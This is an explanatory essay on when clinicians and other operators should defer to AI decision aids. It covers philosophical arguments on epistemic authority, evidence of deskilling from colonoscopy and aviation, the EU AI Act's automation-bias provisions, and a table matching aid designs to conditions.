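Even when a doctor knows that a program is more reliable than she is, she has to decide what to do with her own opinion. Philosophers have long discussed the same problem as it arises with human experts. Some argue that the expert's word should replace a person's own reasons, and others that the person should weigh it among them.

In *Epistemic Authority* (2012), Linda Zagzebski adapts Joseph Raz's account of political authority to argue that an authority's judgment should replace a person's own reasons. If the adviser is more likely to be right, a person who keeps weighing her own reasons will sometimes talk herself out of a correct answer. Suppose a program is wrong one time in 20 and a doctor one time in five, their errors are independent, and the question has two possible answers. They disagree in 23 per cent of cases, and the program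 is right in 19 of every 23 disagreements. If the doctor always defers, she is wrong 5 per cent of the time. If she overrides the program in a quarter of their disagreements, and is no better than chance at choosing which, she is wrong nearly 9 per cent of the time. She can't choose well by overriding whenever her reasons feel convincing, because they may feel convincing every time, as they did in the cases she used to get wrong.

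Jennifer Lackey, another philosopher, objects that someone who has put her own reasons aside can no longer recognise an absurd answer. She would treat the expert as an adviser whose word is evidence, perhaps very strong, to be weighed with the rest. In a disagreement, the odds start at 19 to 4 in the program's favour. Suppose the doctor then learns a fact that was missing from the program's input and is ten times as likely to turn up when the program is wrong as when it is right. The odds become 19 to 40, so the program is right only about a third of the time.

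Much of the disagreement depends on whether the program has already used the doctor's reason for doubting its answer. If the patient's age and fever went into that answer, a doctor who uses them as reasons to doubt it is counting them twice. But the answer doesn't account for the borrowed amoxicillin, and the program's overall record doesn't show how well it does when such a fact is missing.

The doctor can follow that rule only if she can tell which facts the program used. Woods's example of a program that accepted extra facts but ignored them shows how easily she could get this wrong. A recommending aid should therefore list the facts behind its answer and the relevant ones it lacked. The doctor could then defer to the aid on the facts it used and apply her own judgment to the ones it lacked.

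### Agency and the duty to judge

Jovchevski and colleagues think deferring to a machine can be wrong for reasons unrelated to accuracy. They distinguish following it without checking, which they regard as a form of negligence, from following it after seeing evidence that it is mistaken. As an example of the second, they cite a pathology experiment in which 28 specialists made 560 estimates with an AI's help. In 67 of these, the specialists replaced their own assessment with the AI's, which improved 29 answers and made 38 worse.

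Their first objection concerns agency, a person's capacity to act on her own beliefs. A radiologist might see a nodule with irregular, spiky edges in a heavy smoker's lung and be confident that the edges and the smoking both call for more tests. If she sends the patient home because the program labels the nodule benign, she acts against her own belief. Jovchevski and colleagues concede that this objection doesn't cover an operator who is unsure and has good grounds for trusting the machine more than herself. For that operator, they would look at whether her trust falls when the machine keeps making mistakes. If it never does, she is no longer responding to evidence.

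They also blame institutions. A hospital that requires staff to justify each override in writing, but not each acceptance, teaches them that their judgment is suspect. In a Canadian survey they mention, many judges and lawyers didn't think risk-assessment programs were especially reliable but liked using them anyway, because doing so reduced the personal and professional risk of a decision.

The second objection is that when a decision could kill or seriously harm someone, the operator owes that person a justification based on the facts of the case. An operator can't meet this obligation by pointing out that the system is usually right, because that isn't a fact about the case. This argument draws on the debate over autonomous weapons, where many hold that respect for human dignity requires human judgment before anyone uses lethal force. On this view, having an operator approve whatever appears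 on the screen is worse than openly automating the decision, because people wrongly believe that someone has exercised judgment.

A patient might answer that he would rather have the correct diagnosis. If the program is right in most of its disagreements with the radiologist, preserving her agency is worse for his health. Doctors already act on laboratory results without repeating the chemistry, because the laboratory is reliable, and few people think they fail in a duty by doing so. Jovchevski and colleagues accept deference when a system reliably and significantly outperforms people at a task that people can't check in a reasonable time. Their case for critique is strongest when the operator has evidence that the machine ignored, which is also when deferring is most likely to lead to a wrong decision.

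If nominal approval is worse than open automation, it may sometimes be more honest to let a clearly superior machine decide and hold the organisation responsible for the result. Jovchevski and colleagues instead propose two ways to make deference harder. A reflection machine asks the operator questions, such as why the system gave this answer, what else might explain the facts, and what it may have overlooked. A defeater is a built-in signal that the advice may be wrong. It can undercut the advice by showing that the data behind it are unreliable, or rebut it by presenting evidence for a different answer. In the lung case, a rebutting defeater would display the spiky edges and smoking history next to the word "benign".

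Both tools are critics that examine the machine's proposal instead of the person's. They have the same problems as other critics, several of which Jovchevski and colleagues acknowledge. Operators may ignore defeaters if there are too many, answer the questions mechanically, or have no time for either. The researchers think a reflection machine carries less risk of automation bias because it asks questions rather than asserting facts. That seems optimistic, since a question about one alternative also draws attention away from the others. Their argument is philosophical, and they offer no experiment showing that either tool leads to better decisions.

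### The reply from skill

Recommendations may also cause harm later. People who stop making judgments can lose the ability to make them, and then they cannot check the machine or take over from it.

The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can become cancerous. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to mark possible growths on the screen. They compared examinations done without the AI before and after its introduction. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before and 22.4 per cent of 648 patients after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

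If the AI caused the fall, about one patient in 17 left with an adenoma that the same doctors would have found a few months earlier. But nobody randomised the introduction of the AI, so something else may have changed at the same time. The patients may have differed in ways that the statistical adjustment missed. The centres also did many more colonoscopies in the later period, counting those with AI, so the doctors may have been more tired or hurried. There were only 19 doctors, all experienced, so the study can't show what happens to trainees who haven't yet learned the skill. A fall within months might also reflect a lapse of attention, which could recover faster than a lost skill.

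People in aviation have had the same worry for longer. In 2009, ice on an Air France jet led to inconsistent speed readings, the autopilot shut off, and the crew stalled the aircraft, which crashed into the Atlantic. Kahn and colleagues report that a confusing flood of alerts contributed, and that the accident raised concern about pilots losing skills they seldom use. But automation has made flying much safer overall, so the lesson may be to give pilots more practice without it rather than to remove it.

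The skill argument matters more when people will often have to work without the machine. Few people mind that accountants have become slower at long division, but a doctor still needs her judgment when the hospital loses its computers for a day, or to notice that the program is wrong. A critiquing aid should preserve more of that judgment than a recommending aid, because she has to produce a proposal every time. The colonoscopy study can't confirm this because it had no group that used a critiquing aid.

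### What European law asks

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act is one of the few laws to name automation bias. It applies to "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, credit and medical devices. Makers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output correctly, override or disregard it, and stop the system. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, particularly when the system gives information or recommendations for a human decision. For some systems that identify people from biometric data such as faces, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

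The article doesn't require a person to judge first, and it sets no limit on how often operators may accept wrong advice. Awareness is a modest requirement, and Skitka's lesson on omission and commission errors reduced only commission errors. The biometric rule may do more if the two people work separately, unlike Skitka's two-person crews.

These duties are not yet in force. Most were due to apply in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect that July, postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Act exempts systems used only for military purposes, such as Patriot and Aegis.

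### Choosing a design

A hospital may need more than one kind of aid. A program could renew routine prescriptions by itself, recommend a drug dose during a cardiac arrest, and critique the doctor's plan for a patient with five illnesses.

| Condition | Design it favours | What has to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Routine cases, and the machine is clearly more accurate | The machine decides, and people audit a sample | It recognises cases beyond its competence |
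| Seconds to act | Automatic action or a single recommendation | Delay would do more harm than the machine's likely mistakes |
| The machine is more accurate but may lack some facts | A recommendation that lists the facts behind it | The operator can see what is missing and has time to act on it |
| The operator is at least as accurate, or the machine's knowledge has gaps | A critique | Most objections are right, and there is time to read them |
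| The operator must be able to work without the machine | A critique, or a recommendation with regular unaided practice | Someone tests unaided performance |

To find out which condition applies, an organisation has to test the person alone, the machine alone and the two together on the same cases. Researchers often skip the test of the machine alone. Fewer than one in ten of the 1,955 comparisons that Vaccaro and colleagues collected in 2026 included a result for the AI alone.
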